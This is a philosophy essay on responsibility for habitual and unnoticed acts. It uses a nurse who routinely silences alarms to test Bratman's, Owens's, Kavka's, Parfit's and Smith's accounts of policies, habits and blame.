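Step 1 relies on a theory of personal identity. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks that Bratman does little to develop this theory, and doubts that a policy can exclude all the reasoning Bratman needs it to exclude. The woman might think "I want revenge, and this would get it for me" or "Revenge is justified, and this would achieve it". Bratman claims that a policy against giving weight to the desire rules out both thoughts. The reviewer does not see how it rules out the second, which does not mention the desire. If the reviewer is right, such policies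 may control people's thinking least when people are not reflecting on themselves, as is usually the case when they act from habit.

Wallace (2014), in *Reasons, Policies, and the Real Self*, makes a more basic criticism. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational and Social Agency*, he argues that nobody can identify with a desire unless she believes that she has good reason to act on it. On this view, a policy can establish where a person stands only if it rests on her judgement about reasons. Bratman accepts that such a judgement can establish where she stands but denies that it is necessary. He thinks it is enough for her to be committed to treating something as a reason and satisfied with that commitment.

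Bratman's position is most attractive when a person's reasons don't settle what to do. He often uses Sartre's story of a young man in wartime who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man may believe that neither choice is better, and that the two are not even comparable, but he still has to decide which to build his life around. Wallace replies that such cases are rarer than they seem. Even when two ways of life are equally valuable, a person's own interests, talents and emotional vulnerabilities usually give him conclusive reason to choose one of them.

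The best reply to Wallace comes from the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who distinguishes a tie from a case where the options cannot be compared. A small advantage on one side breaks a tie, but it need not settle a choice between options that cannot be compared. Suppose a woman cannot compare a life of public service with a life devoted to her family. If she then learns that she would be rather good at public service, it doesn't follow that she should become an absent parent. The reviewer also responds to a related argument by Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith, who imagine someone committed to a desire that she believes would not survive rational scrutiny. They conclude that she would not be acting autonomously if she followed it. The reviewer's response is that a commitment does not represent a person's own standpoint if she judges against it, but the example does not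 show that she must judge in its favour for it to do so.

This reply seems right, but it limits the role of policies. If a negative judgement is enough to stop a policy from representing where someone stands, then her judgement settles where she stands whenever she has made one. Elijah Millgram's example of an academic who gives up his career to escape Nazi Germany supports the same conclusion. The academic abandons most of his plans and policies at once, and he seems fully self-governing when he does it. Bratman answers that some very general plan must still be guiding him. The reviewer suggests instead that he may be guided by his judgement that he has been getting things wrong. This is easier to believe than Bratman's answer, because the man has just seen most of his plans become useless.

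Bratman now also compares a person who carries out a plan over time with people who act together. When two people paint a house together, each intends to do it partly by way of the other's intention, and they fit their plans to each other. Similarly, a candidate who plans in the afternoon how to answer certain interview questions that evening then gives answers that fit her plan. Sartre's young man would break this connection if he decided to stay with his mother and later changed his mind. Each decision might express something he values, so he would govern himself at both times, but he would do so less well over the whole period. The comparison helps explain why people care about sticking to their policies, but it helps little with habits, since the nurse had no earlier plan about the alarm to fit her movements to.

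### The swimmer and the party guest

Owens argues that habits explain action differently from policies, and that philosophers have missed this because they assume that every intentional act must seem good to the person in some way. Joseph Raz, for instance, thinks that people act intentionally only if they see some point in what they do. To show why someone might believe this, Owens describes a man who eats sawdust. The man knows what he is doing, but he doesn't expect it to give him pleasure, nourish him or even relieve his craving. A vitamin deficiency might explain his behaviour, but we still cannot make sense of it.

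In one example, Chris arrives at a beach in his swimming trunks and finds that most people there are naked. He has never undressed in public. When he has to choose what to do, he thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on. He isn't embarrassed about his body, and he doesn't weigh anything up. In another example, Sarah lets slip to an author at a party that she has read his book, and he asks about a chapter she disliked. The truth will hurt him without improving the book, and it may damage her career. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tactfully tells him she had some reservations. Owens says that neither of them sees any good in the particular act, but that they make perfect sense, unlike the man with the sawdust.

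A policy stops making sense of an act once the person sees that her reasons for the policy have gone. Suppose a runner took up running because she thought it would add five years to her life, and then learns that it is more likely to give her a seizure. Owens says that if she keeps running only because it is her policy, she is like someone acting under hypnotic suggestion. Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a person is paid to intend to drink something unpleasant, depends on the same point.

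A habit does not depend on reasons in this way. Owens's daily walker might have formed his habit for conflicting reasons, walking one day to please his parents and the next to defy them. His walk can still make sense even if he knows that neither reason applies any longer.

According to Owens, a person's view of a habit itself controls that habit. Sarah would not act out of truthfulness if she judged truthfulness to be worthless. She need not be thinking about its value at the party, or ever have thought about it, as long as she doesn't judge it worthless. But the habit has to be valuable for its own sake. If she valued truthfulness only because it usually has good effects, it would be hard to understand why she told the truth when she could see that doing so would have none.

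Sarah's case is more convincing than Chris's. Many people value honesty for its own sake, but it is less clear what is admirable about wearing trunks, and without some such value Chris may just be doing what he has always done. Someone who agrees with Raz can also say that if Sarah values being truthful, she sees something good in telling the truth to this author. Owens replies that this requires a further assumption, because a habit's value does not automatically pass to each act that comes from it. He is probably right, but his account of Sarah covers only habits that people value for their own sake, and most habits are not like that. He says of smoking, for example, that people who think it a bad habit smoke intentionally only if they see something to be said for it.

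### Whether habits are automatic

Chris and Sarah both stop and choose, so some philosophers would deny that they are acting from habit. Ryle thought that habit works without attention, Holton holds that it excludes choice, and Pollard's definition requires habitual behaviour to be automatic.

Douskos (2018), in *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual Acts*, argues that automaticity is only one result of habituation. Repetition also shapes people's feelings and motives, which affect how they deliberate. So an act can follow from careful thought and still need a habit to explain it. The nurse, for example, might think about an alarm one night and decide, after a few seconds, that it is not worth getting up for. If she decides easily because hundreds of false alarms have dulled her concern, we need to mention the habit to explain what she did. John Stuart Mill had already described both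 kinds of case in a passage that Owens quotes, writing that people sometimes act from habit without consciousness and sometimes with a conscious volition that has become habitual.

The dispute is partly about how to use the word "habit". The American philosopher John Dewey used it so broadly that a single murderous attack could show a man's habit of giving way to anger, even if he never did anything like it again. Felletti would call that a character trait, because she thinks a habit requires repetition. But the choice of definition affects what an appeal to habit can excuse. If every habitual act is automatic, then "I did it out of habit" implies "I wasn't thinking". On Douskos's view it doesn't, and we have to ask what the person was thinking.

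Kalis and Ometto accept that people act from habit without deliberating first, but deny that this makes their acts mindless. They follow Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) described intentional acts as those to which a certain kind of question "Why?" applies. Suppose someone is leaning against a doorbell, and a neighbour asks why she is ringing it. If she answers that she didn't know she was ringing it, she wasn't doing so intentionally. The same is true if she knew only because she had heard the noise and worked out that she was causing it. When people act intentionally, they know what they are doing without having to observe it, and they know what it is for. A cook who reaches for an onion can say that she is going to chop it for a risotto, which is for Christmas dinner, even if she didn't say any of this to herself beforehand. For Kalis and Ometto, her reaching for the onion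 is intentional because she knows how these steps fit together for as long as she is cooking.

On this view the runner's habit is no obstacle. She reaches for her shoes in order to go running, and she can say so. If she has forgotten about her knee, she is surprised by the situation, not by what her hand is doing.

Critics object that people often invent explanations of what they have done, and Carruthers's work on habits gives the objection some force. Kalis and Ometto discuss a version from Michael Brownstein, who points out that players catching a ball give mistaken accounts of how it was moving. They answer that the players are wrong about the ball but know that they are running to a certain spot to catch it. This answer works for the players but is less convincing in general, because Kalis and Ometto define intentional action by what the person takes herself to be doing, and they do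 not show that someone who explains a habitual act afterwards had this knowledge while acting. They grant that the Soviet soldiers may not have had it.

### Whose act the press was

Ryle's remark about pure habit implies that the nurse did not silence the alarm on purpose, but he would not have excused her for that reason. He says that to decide whether a boy is at fault for tying the wrong knot, we find out whether he had learnt the right one and whether anything prevented him from tying it. We do not look for an act of will. The nurse knew how to check an alarm, she had done it for months, and nobody was holding her back. If she said that her habit prevented her, Ryle could answer that a habit is just a disposition to act in a certain way, not a separate thing that makes her act.

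The causal theory, at least in its stricter forms, gives the nurse a better defence. If no intention caused the press, it was not an intentional act of hers. Lumer imagines a reckless driver who goes further and argues that nobody can control their driving consciously, so careful drivers are merely lucky to have better habits. The nurse could make the same argument about nurses. But as Lumer notes, such a driver is usually accused of failing to check for other cars. The nurse is likewise accused of failing to look, and that charge stands even if the press was not intentional.

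If unconscious desires can guide an act, as Railton and Arpaly believe, we need to know how selective the nurse's habit was. Suppose the monitor had sounded the different, louder tone that signals a cardiac arrest. If she would have jumped up, she was still distinguishing between alarms, even if unconsciously, and silencing this one probably reflected her view that ordinary alarms could wait. If she would have silenced the louder alarm too, it is much harder to see her act as guided by anything she wanted. Felletti's account does not require a hidden desire, and treats silencing the alarm as the nurse's action, though not an intentional one, provided that the nurse could still have controlled it.

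On Bratman's theory, she was not acting on a policy when she silenced the alarm, because she had never settled on one. Compare a colleague who studied the figures in his first week and decided to silence every first alarm and go to the bedside only if it sounded again within a minute. One night he silences a real alarm while his mind is on a chart. He notices as little as she did, but he is carrying out a decision that he made and can explain. If he also decided, with a clear head, that uninterrupted work should count for more than a risk of one in 400, he has a self-governing policy, and his act reflects his own standpoint in a way that hers does not. This does not excuse her, because self-governance is a demanding standard, and people plainly deserve blame for some acts that fall short of it, such as those done out of spite or weakness.

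Owens would find it easier than Bratman to count the press as hers, but not for the reason that applies to Sarah, since nobody values silencing alarms for its own sake. The press was intentional only if it still depended on her seeing some good in it, such as a quiet ward. It isn't enough that she would have stopped if she had noticed, because nail-biters can often stop too. Her past choices distinguish her from nail-biters. But Owens counts the movement of his own tongue as unintentional partly because he is normally unaware of it, and she was hardly more aware of moving her hand.

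For Kalis and Ometto, whether she silenced the alarm intentionally depends on what she would have said if someone had stopped her with her finger on the button and asked why she was pressing it. If she would have said "I'm turning it off so that I can finish this chart", she silenced it intentionally and for a reason. If she would have said "Turning what off?", she did it no more intentionally than the woman who leaned on the doorbell. Her failure to remember it a minute later does not settle the question, because people quickly forget trivial things they did deliberately.

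## When the policy and the act deserve different verdicts

Even if the press was the nurse's own act, we need not judge it as we judge her habit. The habit covers thousands of acts, and a good excuse for one of them may not excuse the habit.

### A year of alarms

Suppose the nurse silences all 4,000 alarms that sound while she is on duty each year. Since one in 400 is real, she runs a 0.25 per cent risk each time of ignoring a patient in trouble. Over the year she can expect to silence about ten real alarms. If the alarms are independent, the chance that she silences no real alarm all year is (399/400)^4000, or about 1 in 22,000. Looking at the patient every time, at 30 seconds a visit, would take about 33 hours a year.

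On these figures, she had probably silenced dozens of real alarms before the night the patient came to harm. Presumably those patients recovered on their own, or somebody else went to them. She had been lucky, and the years without an incident were poor evidence that her habit was safe.

After the accident she might say, "It was almost certainly a false alarm." That is true of that one press, and it might excuse a visitor to the ward who silenced a single alarm. It doesn't excuse her habit, which was almost certain to make her ignore a real alarm sooner or later.

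The arithmetic doesn't support the conclusion that each press was right and only the habit was wrong. Spending 33 hours to find ten real alarms is the same as spending 30 seconds on a 1 in 400 chance, 4,000 times over. Either way, the nurse spends about three hours and twenty minutes on checks for every patient she finds in trouble. If that is a reasonable use of her time over a year, then 30 seconds was a reasonable use of it that night. The yearly figures make this clearer, because a risk of 0.25 per cent is easier to dismiss than ten patients. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who warned against considering an act "as if it were single and insulated" and thought we should ask what would happen if people generally did acts of that class.

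So adding up the risks changes which excuses are plausible, but does not by itself make a policy of justified acts bad. An act and a policy can deserve opposite verdicts only if the policy does some good or harm beyond the effects of the separate acts. Between 1955 and 1986, several philosophers described ways this could happen.

### Judges, promises and rules of thumb

John Rawls defended utilitarianism, the theory that morality depends on what best promotes general happiness, against an objection from E. F. Carritt. Carritt had argued that utilitarians would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if everyone believed him guilty and his death would stop a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls replied that Carritt had confused two questions. If a boy asks why J went to jail yesterday, his father will say that J robbed a bank and that a court convicted him. If the boy asks why people put each other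 in jail, his father will talk about protecting good people from bad ones. A legislator may choose a penal system for its consequences, but a judge working within it has to ask whether J broke the law.

To hang Carritt's innocent man, a society would need officials with authority to frame people. Rawls calls this imaginary institution "telishment". The officials would be hard to keep in check, and citizens would never know whether a convicted man had done anything or whether they might be next. So even if a single hanging might do more good than harm, the institution that permitted it almost certainly would not.

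Rawls treats promises in a similar way. Promising is useful because the person who promises gives up the right to decide later by weighing all the consequences. If someone broke a promise and explained only that breaking it was best on the whole, we would doubt that he knew what a promise was. The practice does allow some excuses, and one may be that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences.

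The nurse's habit can't protect her as the law protects a judge. Rawls distinguishes rules of thumb from the rules of a practice, which make certain acts possible. Nobody can steal a base without the game of baseball, and a batter who asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion would be taken to be joking. A rule of thumb only sums up what has usually turned out best, so anyone following it can always ask whether it suits the present case. "Alarms are usually false" is at most a rule of thumb. If the hospital had told its nurses to silence every first alarm, she would have a better answer to the patient's family, and they could take their complaint to whoever wrote the instruction. But people can silence alarms without such an instruction, so it would not be a practice in Rawls's strict sense. It would also be a weak defence for a nurse who could see her patient turning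 blue.

### Useful motives and wrong acts

*Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams, 1976) considers the theory that one pattern of motives is morally better than another to the extent that it is more useful. In Adams's example, an art lover called Jack planned to spend the morning at Chartres cathedral but is so excited that he stays all day, though he will miss his dinner and have to drive for hours in the dark, which he hates. While he looks at the carvings on the choir screen, which he enjoys less than the rest of the cathedral, he knows that he would be happier on the whole if he skipped them and left earlier.

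Under act utilitarianism, which requires the most useful act every time, Jack is wrong to stay at the screen. But if he had cared enough about usefulness to leave, he would probably have enjoyed the whole cathedral much less. So his motives may be the best he could have, even though they lead him to act wrongly. The day's pleasure can't justify the minutes at the screen, because it came from the enthusiasm that kept him there, not from the minutes themselves.

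One might object that we shouldn't judge the policy and the act separately. Suppose Jack used to be painfully conscientious and took training to become more carefree. We don't say that a man was right to jump from a burning building but wrong to hit the ground. Adams answers that a man who has jumped can no longer avoid the ground, but Jack can leave the screen if he wants to. Staying is a new choice, and Jack may never have thought of visiting Chartres when he took the training. More generally, a person may have had excellent reasons to acquire a standing policy and still have to ask whether to act on it today.

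Adams himself doubts that usefulness is all that matters in a motive. A general's bloodthirstiness may occasionally do more good than kindness would, but it still seems the worse motive. He also thinks it odd to call Jack's few minutes at the choir screen a breach of moral duty. He suggests that a utilitarian might count an act as a duty only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. Such a conscience would not object to Jack's time at the screen, but it would object to shoplifting even when the theft did almost no harm. It would presumably tolerate most small risks too, since someone who worried about all of them would have little peace. But it would object to a nurse ignoring alarms, because that is so likely to hurt someone eventually.

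### Intentions that are right to form and wrong to carry out

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, found a similar conflict in a case where millions of lives are at stake. He imagines a nation threatened by a nuclear rival and argues roughly as follows:

1. The nation can prevent an attack only by threatening to retaliate, and its rival would probably discover a bluff. So it has to intend to retaliate.
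2. If it really has this intention, the rival will very probably not attack, and the nation will never have to act on it.
3. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, so it would be wrong.
4. When a disaster on this scale threatens, it is right to do what is most likely to prevent it, provided that this involves only a small risk of doing something terrible.
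5. So it is right for the nation to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

The conclusion contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious, since a man who sets out to murder his neighbour is no better if he finds that the neighbour has just died of a heart attack. Kavka's explanation is that intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and when it works, the intended act never happens.

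People can accept this reasoning without approving of nuclear weapons. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan also rejects the argument that deterrence is immoral because it requires a wrongful intention, though he believes there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence.

Kavka adds that a rational and morally good leader could not form the intention, because he would see conclusive reasons not to carry it out. He would first have to make himself worse, perhaps through re-education that taught him to care more about revenge than about innocent people. Kavka distinguishes two kinds of risk. Someone who drives a sick friend to hospital too fast risks killing a person by accident, while a gentle boy who joins a violent gang risks becoming someone who kills on purpose. The nurse ran a milder version of the boy's risk in her early years on the ward, when she was turning, perhaps without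 realising it, into someone who would ignore her patients.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) showed that the difficulty arises even without threats. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, the money will reach her account in the morning. She keeps the money even if she then changes her mind and doesn't drink. She knows that by the afternoon she will already have been paid or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She therefore cannot sincerely intend to drink, and the contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or promising someone else that she will do it. Kavka concludes that people can't intend to do something just because having the intention would benefit them,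 much as they can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them, since their intentions depend on their reasons for the act itself.

This limit applies less to habits, because people can acquire them without considering the whole pattern. A conscientious nurse who saw the figures could hardly have resolved to ignore ten patients in trouble every year, but she could gradually come to do so, one alarm at a time. Still, as Owens points out about the toxin, a useful disposition need not make sense of the acts that come from it.

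### Clare's blameless wrongdoing

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether we should blame people for wrong acts that come from good motives. In one of his cases, a woman called Clare can save either her own child or several strangers. She saves her child because she loves him, and the strangers die. Clare acts wrongly according to the theories Parfit is testing, on which the right act is the one with the best outcome. But these theories also imply that parents should love their children, since the world would be much worse if they didn't. So it would be wrong for Clare to rid herself of her love in order to act better in a rare emergency. Parfit calls her act *blameless wrongdoing* because it is wrong, but she doesn't deserve blame for acting from a motive that it would be wrong for her to lose.

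Adams's objection about Jack can also be made about Clare. Nobody forced her, and she could have saved the strangers. Parfit discusses a parallel objection about people whose motives lead them to act irrationally. He replies that even if such a person could have acted otherwise, she can say that it would have been very hard, and that it would have been irrational to change her motives to make it easier. Clare can say something similar, but the strength of her excuse then depends on how hard it would have been to act otherwise. It is hard to imagine anything more difficult than leaving one's own child to die. A father who gives his son a job that a better candidate deserved may also act from love, but he could have resisted it without much trouble, and we blame him.

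A further condition seems to be that the person could not have had a better motive. Love that stopped whenever enough strangers were in danger would hardly be love, so Clare can't simply add an exception for emergencies. Many habits are easier to adjust. The nurse could have silenced alarms only when she had just come from the bedside, and looked at the patient every other time. Even if she couldn't have, Clare's excuse wouldn't apply to her, because she should have given up the habit.

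### Gauthier on rational dispositions

David Gauthier denied that the two verdicts can differ in this way, at least when they concern rationality. He defended this view in a 1984 article on deterrence and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Suppose that two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest, and the one whose crop ripens first has already received his help. He will gain nothing more by helping in return. But if his neighbour can tell whether he keeps his word, the neighbour will help him only if he does, so he benefits from being disposed to keep it. Gauthier claims that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to do the acts that express it. The farmer should therefore help his neighbour, even though he would now do better to stay at home. In the 1984 article, Gauthier drew the same conclusion about retaliation after a failed nuclear threat.

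His view explains why a person can't have all the benefits of a commitment if she reopens the question each time, a point Bratman also stressed in his account of policies. But Parfit describes a case that counts against this view. Two men live on an island, and one of them has a bomb. He always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him, and he uses the bomb to enslave the other man. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats and making sure his master can see the change. This is a sensible gamble, since threatening him is now pointless. Then one day the master forgets, and threatens to blow up the island unless the slave hands over a coconut. The slave refuses, knowing what will happen, and they both die.

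Parfit holds that it was rational for the man to acquire this disposition but not to refuse the coconut. Gauthier could reply that if the man had been willing to give in, he would still be a slave. That is true, but it shows only that the disposition was worth the risk, and the man still gave up his life for a coconut. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier withdrew his claim about failed threats and held that it is rational to carry out a plan only if one still expects to do better than if one had never adopted it. Unlike the farmer, the man with the coconut can't expect this.

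A moral version of Gauthier's claim about rationality would be that a good policy makes every act under it right, and perhaps that a bad policy makes every act under it wrong. Parfit (2017), discussing Kant in *Responses*, says that whether an act is wrong cannot depend on the policy behind it, because many policies are sometimes wrong to act on and sometimes not. The nurse's case supports him. If she silences an alarm seconds after checking the patient, she does nothing wrong, even if she acts from the same bad habit.

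### A good policy and a bad result

A policy can still help to excuse an act. Take the nurse's colleague, whose policy is to go to the bedside only if an alarm sounds again within a minute. Suppose that nine in ten real alarms do sound again in that time, but only one in twenty false alarms does. Over a year of 4,000 alarms, his policy compares with the alternatives like this:

| Policy | Real alarms missed | Chance of missing at least one | Time spent checking |
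|---|---|---|---|
| Silence every alarm | about 10 | over 99.99% | none |
| Go only if it sounds again | about 1 | about 63% | under 2 hours |
| Go every time | none | none | about 33 hours |

The colleague is as likely to miss a real alarm over ten years as the nurse is in one year, so her habit can't be wrong just because a bad result is nearly certain. A nurse who goes to every alarm will sometimes be adjusting a slipped sensor when a patient across the ward needs help. If the colleague spends the 31 hours he saves on sicker patients, his policy may well be the best available.

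When he misses a real alarm, he can say that it was probably false, and also that he expected to miss about one a year and accepted this for the sake of patients who needed him more. This justifies the policy and largely excuses the act, as long as he had good evidence for his figures and no reason that night to make an exception. If the patient's wife had called out as the alarm sounded, he could have gone to the bed at once, and his policy would not excuse him for staying at the desk. The nurse can't defend herself this way even on an ordinary night. She had never compared the time her habit saved with the harm it did to patients, and if she had, she could hardly have thought that 33 hours a year were worth ten patients.

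## Unchosen acts as expressions of what a person cares about

*Attributionism*, which descends from Hume's account of blame, is the view that a person is responsible for what expresses her evaluative attitudes, whether or not she chose it. Attributionists think that the nurse's failure to consider the harm her habit did may itself be a reason to blame her, because someone who cared more about the patients would probably have considered it. Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, contrasts such views with what he calls *volitionist* views, on which a person is responsible only for what she has chosen, directly or indirectly.

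### Adams on anger and ingratitude

The modern debate grew out of a conflict between two common beliefs, which Adams (1985) points out in *Involuntary Sins*. We blame people for being furious without good cause, but we also think that people are accountable only for what is voluntary. He uses "voluntary" to mean, roughly, something that a person would do at once if, and only if, she fully tried, chose or meant to do it. Sitting down is usually voluntary in this sense, but anger is not, since people often stay angry while trying hard to calm down. After considering three ways to keep both beliefs, Adams gives up the second.

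A man who is unjustly furious but bites his tongue still has a fault, even if his restraint does him credit. Blaming only the voluntary behaviour that anger leads to would overlook that fault. Adams also describes a self-righteous person whose conduct is almost impeccable. He does his duty largely because he loves being in the right against someone else, and the other person feels his contempt. We think he should have done his duty without that motive, even though he could not have got rid of it just by deciding to.

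One could also call anger voluntary because it belongs to the will as medieval philosophers understood it. Adams replies that this changes the meaning of "voluntary" without giving anyone more control over their anger.

Volitionists usually look for an earlier choice, as Aristotle did. Adams imagines a man who realises that he resents a woman who has made great sacrifices for him. Perhaps he made his resentment worse by treating her coldly, but he treated her coldly because he was already ungrateful. Perhaps he should have fought the feeling sooner, but he hadn't noticed it because he cared more about thinking well of himself than about knowing the truth, and he did not choose that either. Even when there is an earlier choice, it may be much less serious than its result. Someone who stays too long in a situation that embitters him may only have been imprudent, yet come out of it full of racist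 resentment.

This argument gives us a reason not to focus on the nurse's early decisions to silence an alarm, none of which was very bad. If she later became indifferent to her patients, Adams would blame her chiefly for the indifference. He would blame her for it even in a year when no patient came to harm, because he thinks a bad motive is a new offence each day a person has it, unlike a disability that someone has brought on himself.

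Adams needs some limit, or people would be to blame for pneumonia and for having no ear for music. He suggests that we are directly responsible for a state of mind if it has an object, as anger is directed at someone, and if it responds to information rich enough for a fairly adequate moral appreciation of that object. This excludes hunger and many of the feelings of small children, but not the beliefs of an officer who grew up in the Hitler Youth and thinks he owes nothing to enemy civilians. Alan Donagan had suggested that such a man might not be culpable. Adams answers that the officer knows the civilians are human beings, which is enough information. In Adams's view, the officer's education gives him a claim to mercy but does not exempt him from blame. This verdict is harsh, since the officer's teachers spent years training him to disregard that information.

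### Scanlon's test and Arpaly's Huckleberry Finn

T. M. Scanlon drew the limit differently in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He calls an attitude *judgement-sensitive* if an ideally rational person would have it whenever she judged there was sufficient reason for it, and lose it when she judged there was not. Fear is judgement-sensitive, because someone who learns that a snake is harmless has reason to stop fearing it. Hunger is not, because it persists however good the reasons for not eating. Real people often go on fearing snakes they know are harmless, but it still makes sense to ask them why. Scanlon thought moral criticism was appropriate only where such a question makes sense. Smith notes that Scanlon's later work puts more weight on how an attitude affects people's relations with each other.

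A person's attitudes may conflict with her conscious opinions, and the attitudes are sometimes better. Adams remarks that people would be "easy prey to fanaticism" if their feelings always gave way to their moral judgements. Nomy Arpaly developed this thought in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) using an example from Mark Twain. Huckleberry Finn is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and he sets off to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaways ask about the man on his raft, he tells them the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he was weak and did wrong.

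Arpaly argues that Huck Finn deserves praise for not betraying Jim. In her reading, Huck's time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, and this stops him from betraying Jim, though he could not state it as a moral reason. A boy who kept quiet because he was afraid of the slave hunters would deserve no such praise. Whether Huck deserves praise depends on which considerations moved him, and he need not have judged that he was acting rightly.

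The same can be true of blame. Smith describes people who sincerely believe in equality and still find themselves treating someone's race as a reason not to hire her. A nurse could likewise believe that every patient matters equally while her attention goes mostly to the patients she likes. Huck's case shows that someone can deserve credit for an act he believes to be wrong. But because Huck knew he was lying to the men, his case doesn't show that someone can deserve credit or blame for an act he doesn't notice.

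### The forgotten birthday

Angela Smith argues that people can be responsible even for what they fail to notice. In her best-known example, she forgot a close friend's birthday. She had not decided to ignore it, and it simply did not occur to her. Yet she apologised, and neither of them doubted that she was responsible. She calls her theory the *rational relations view*, and defends it in several papers, including *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (Smith, 2008). Applied to the birthday, it runs roughly like this:

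1. What people notice, remember and overlook generally depends on what they judge to be important.
2. Such a judgement may be only a tendency to treat some things as mattering more than others.
3. So by forgetting the birthday, Smith may have shown that she judged it, or her friend, to be less important than she should have.
4. It makes sense to ask people to defend their judgements, and to give them up if they can't.
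5. So it makes sense to ask Smith to justify having forgotten, though she never chose to forget. In other words, she is answerable for it.
6. If the judgement also falls short of what she owes her friend, she is blameworthy.

Levy answers that she was responsible only if she could reasonably have been expected to do something that would have made her more likely to remember, such as writing the date in a diary. Smith replies that friends expect each other to remember, not merely to take precautions against forgetting. Besides, she might have forgotten to write the date down. Levy would then have to find an earlier precaution she should have taken against forgetting to do that, and so on. This regress ends if she knowingly skipped one of the precautions. Otherwise Levy has to say that she was not responsible, which means excusing many lapses for which people ordinarily apologise.

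On Smith's theory, we should also ask the nurse why an alarm at a patient's bed no longer caught her attention. She can explain pressing the button by saying that she didn't know she was pressing it, but "I didn't notice" doesn't explain why she had stopped noticing the alarm.

The nurse may have no answer when asked why she was inattentive. Shoemaker thinks it is pointless to demand a justification from someone who can't give one, such as the killer's mother who can't stop loving her son. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, disagrees. He borrows Anscombe's observation that "Why?" can be an appropriate question even when the person answers that there is no reason. He imagines a man who knows that nothing supports his racist attitudes but still treats people insultingly. The man is answerable for these attitudes, and his lack of an answer is part of what is wrong with him. If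 Hubbs is right, the nurse can't escape criticism merely because she has no answer. But the racist's attitudes are clearly about other people, and the nurse's inattention may reflect no attitude towards anyone.

### The dog in the hot car

George Sher holds that a person can be responsible for a lapse that does not reflect a bad judgement. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes Alessandra, who goes to collect her children from school on a hot day and leaves the family dog in the car. The children greet her with a tangled story about misbehaviour and punishment, and she forgets the dog. Hours later it is unconscious from the heat.

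Sher rejects the *searchlight view*, that people are responsible only for what they are aware of. He replaces it with a condition he calls "complicated and unlovely". The part that covers Alessandra has three requirements. She must have had evidence that what she was doing was wrong. Her failure to recognise this must fall below some standard that applies to her. The failure must also result from some combination of her "constitutive attitudes, dispositions, and traits" (quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), meaning the psychology that makes her the person she is. Her forgetting would meet this last requirement if she forgot because she tends to become absorbed in her children's troubles, but not if someone had drugged her coffee.

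On this account Alessandra may love the dog dearly, and a trait as attractive as devotion to her children may be what makes the failure hers. This avoids the implausible claim that anyone who forgets a dog must secretly think little of it, but it makes the blame harder to understand. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, asks whether we are supposed to blame her character, her action or her constitution. Sher's condition identifies whose failure it was but doesn't explain why anyone should resent her for it. The reviewer also objects that Alessandra should have known only if she could have known, which leads to theories about people's capacity to remember.

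### Bad people and blameworthy people

Many critics think that attributionists have described something other than blame. Susan Wolf argued that such views yield only the sort of responsibility we ascribe to earthquakes and defective tyres. Levy grants that a person's attitudes can show her to be morally flawed, but denies that she is always to blame for her flaws. He argues that attributionists themselves criticize people during a passing mental illness without blaming them. Shoemaker allows that a person's attitudes can reflect badly on her, but thinks others may sanction her only if further conditions are met.

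Smith replies by comparing two kinds of criticism. She was mortified when she failed a hearing test as a child, but nobody could have asked her to defend her hearing. If someone calls her selfish, however, he challenges her to justify how she treats other people's needs, or to admit that she can't. We don't challenge a dog in this way when we call it vicious, because a dog makes no judgements about reasons. Smith thinks that if we call an adult's judgements bad but deny that he is responsible for them, we treat him as someone to manage instead of someone to reason with.

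The hardest case for Smith is Robert Alton Harris, who suffered horrific abuse as a child and later murdered two young men. He is said to have suggested afterwards that he and his accomplice dress up as police officers and break the news to the parents. Levy's view seems to imply that Harris was not responsible for his cruelty if he became cruel through no fault of his own. Smith separates how Harris became cruel from whether he was answerable for judging that other people's lives didn't matter. She allows that his childhood may make him open to less serious criticism, since it made the value of other people harder for him to appreciate, but she thinks he was as fully responsible as anyone else.

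Levy's other main objection in *The Good, the Bad, and the Blameworthy* is that attributionists leave too little room for ignorance. He suggests that if plants turned out to feel pain, attributionists would have to blame everyone who had ever walked on a lawn. Smith answers that people violate no reasonable moral standard by walking on grass when they have no reason to think it feels anything. The nurse can't use this excuse, because she had good reason to think that some alarms were real.

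Smith's reply shows that we can do more than grade people for attitudes they did not choose, but not that we may make them suffer for those attitudes, and she agrees that punishment needs a further justification. Adams thinks that the state, or even a university or a club, should punish only voluntary acts and omissions, though he admits that he isn't sure why. Reproach, unlike punishment, requires no special authority, and children can rightly reproach their parents. So the patient's son may reproach the nurse if she is indifferent, but on Adams's view the hospital may not discipline her for indifference alone. The press that night does not obviously strengthen the hospital's case, because Adams holds that people do voluntarily only what they know they are doing. The many alarms that she knowingly silenced in earlier years would give the hospital a better case.

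### Implanted values

Smith argues that people can be answerable for attitudes they never chose without being answerable for attitudes that someone else put into their heads. She imagines a man under hypnosis who thinks "Jones is evil" whenever the telephone rings, though Jones is his best friend and the thought puzzles him. Asking him to defend the thought would make no sense, because it has no connection with what he thinks he has reason to believe. Scanlon likewise held that hypnosis and brain stimulation excuse a person when they cut the link between what he does and his own judgements.

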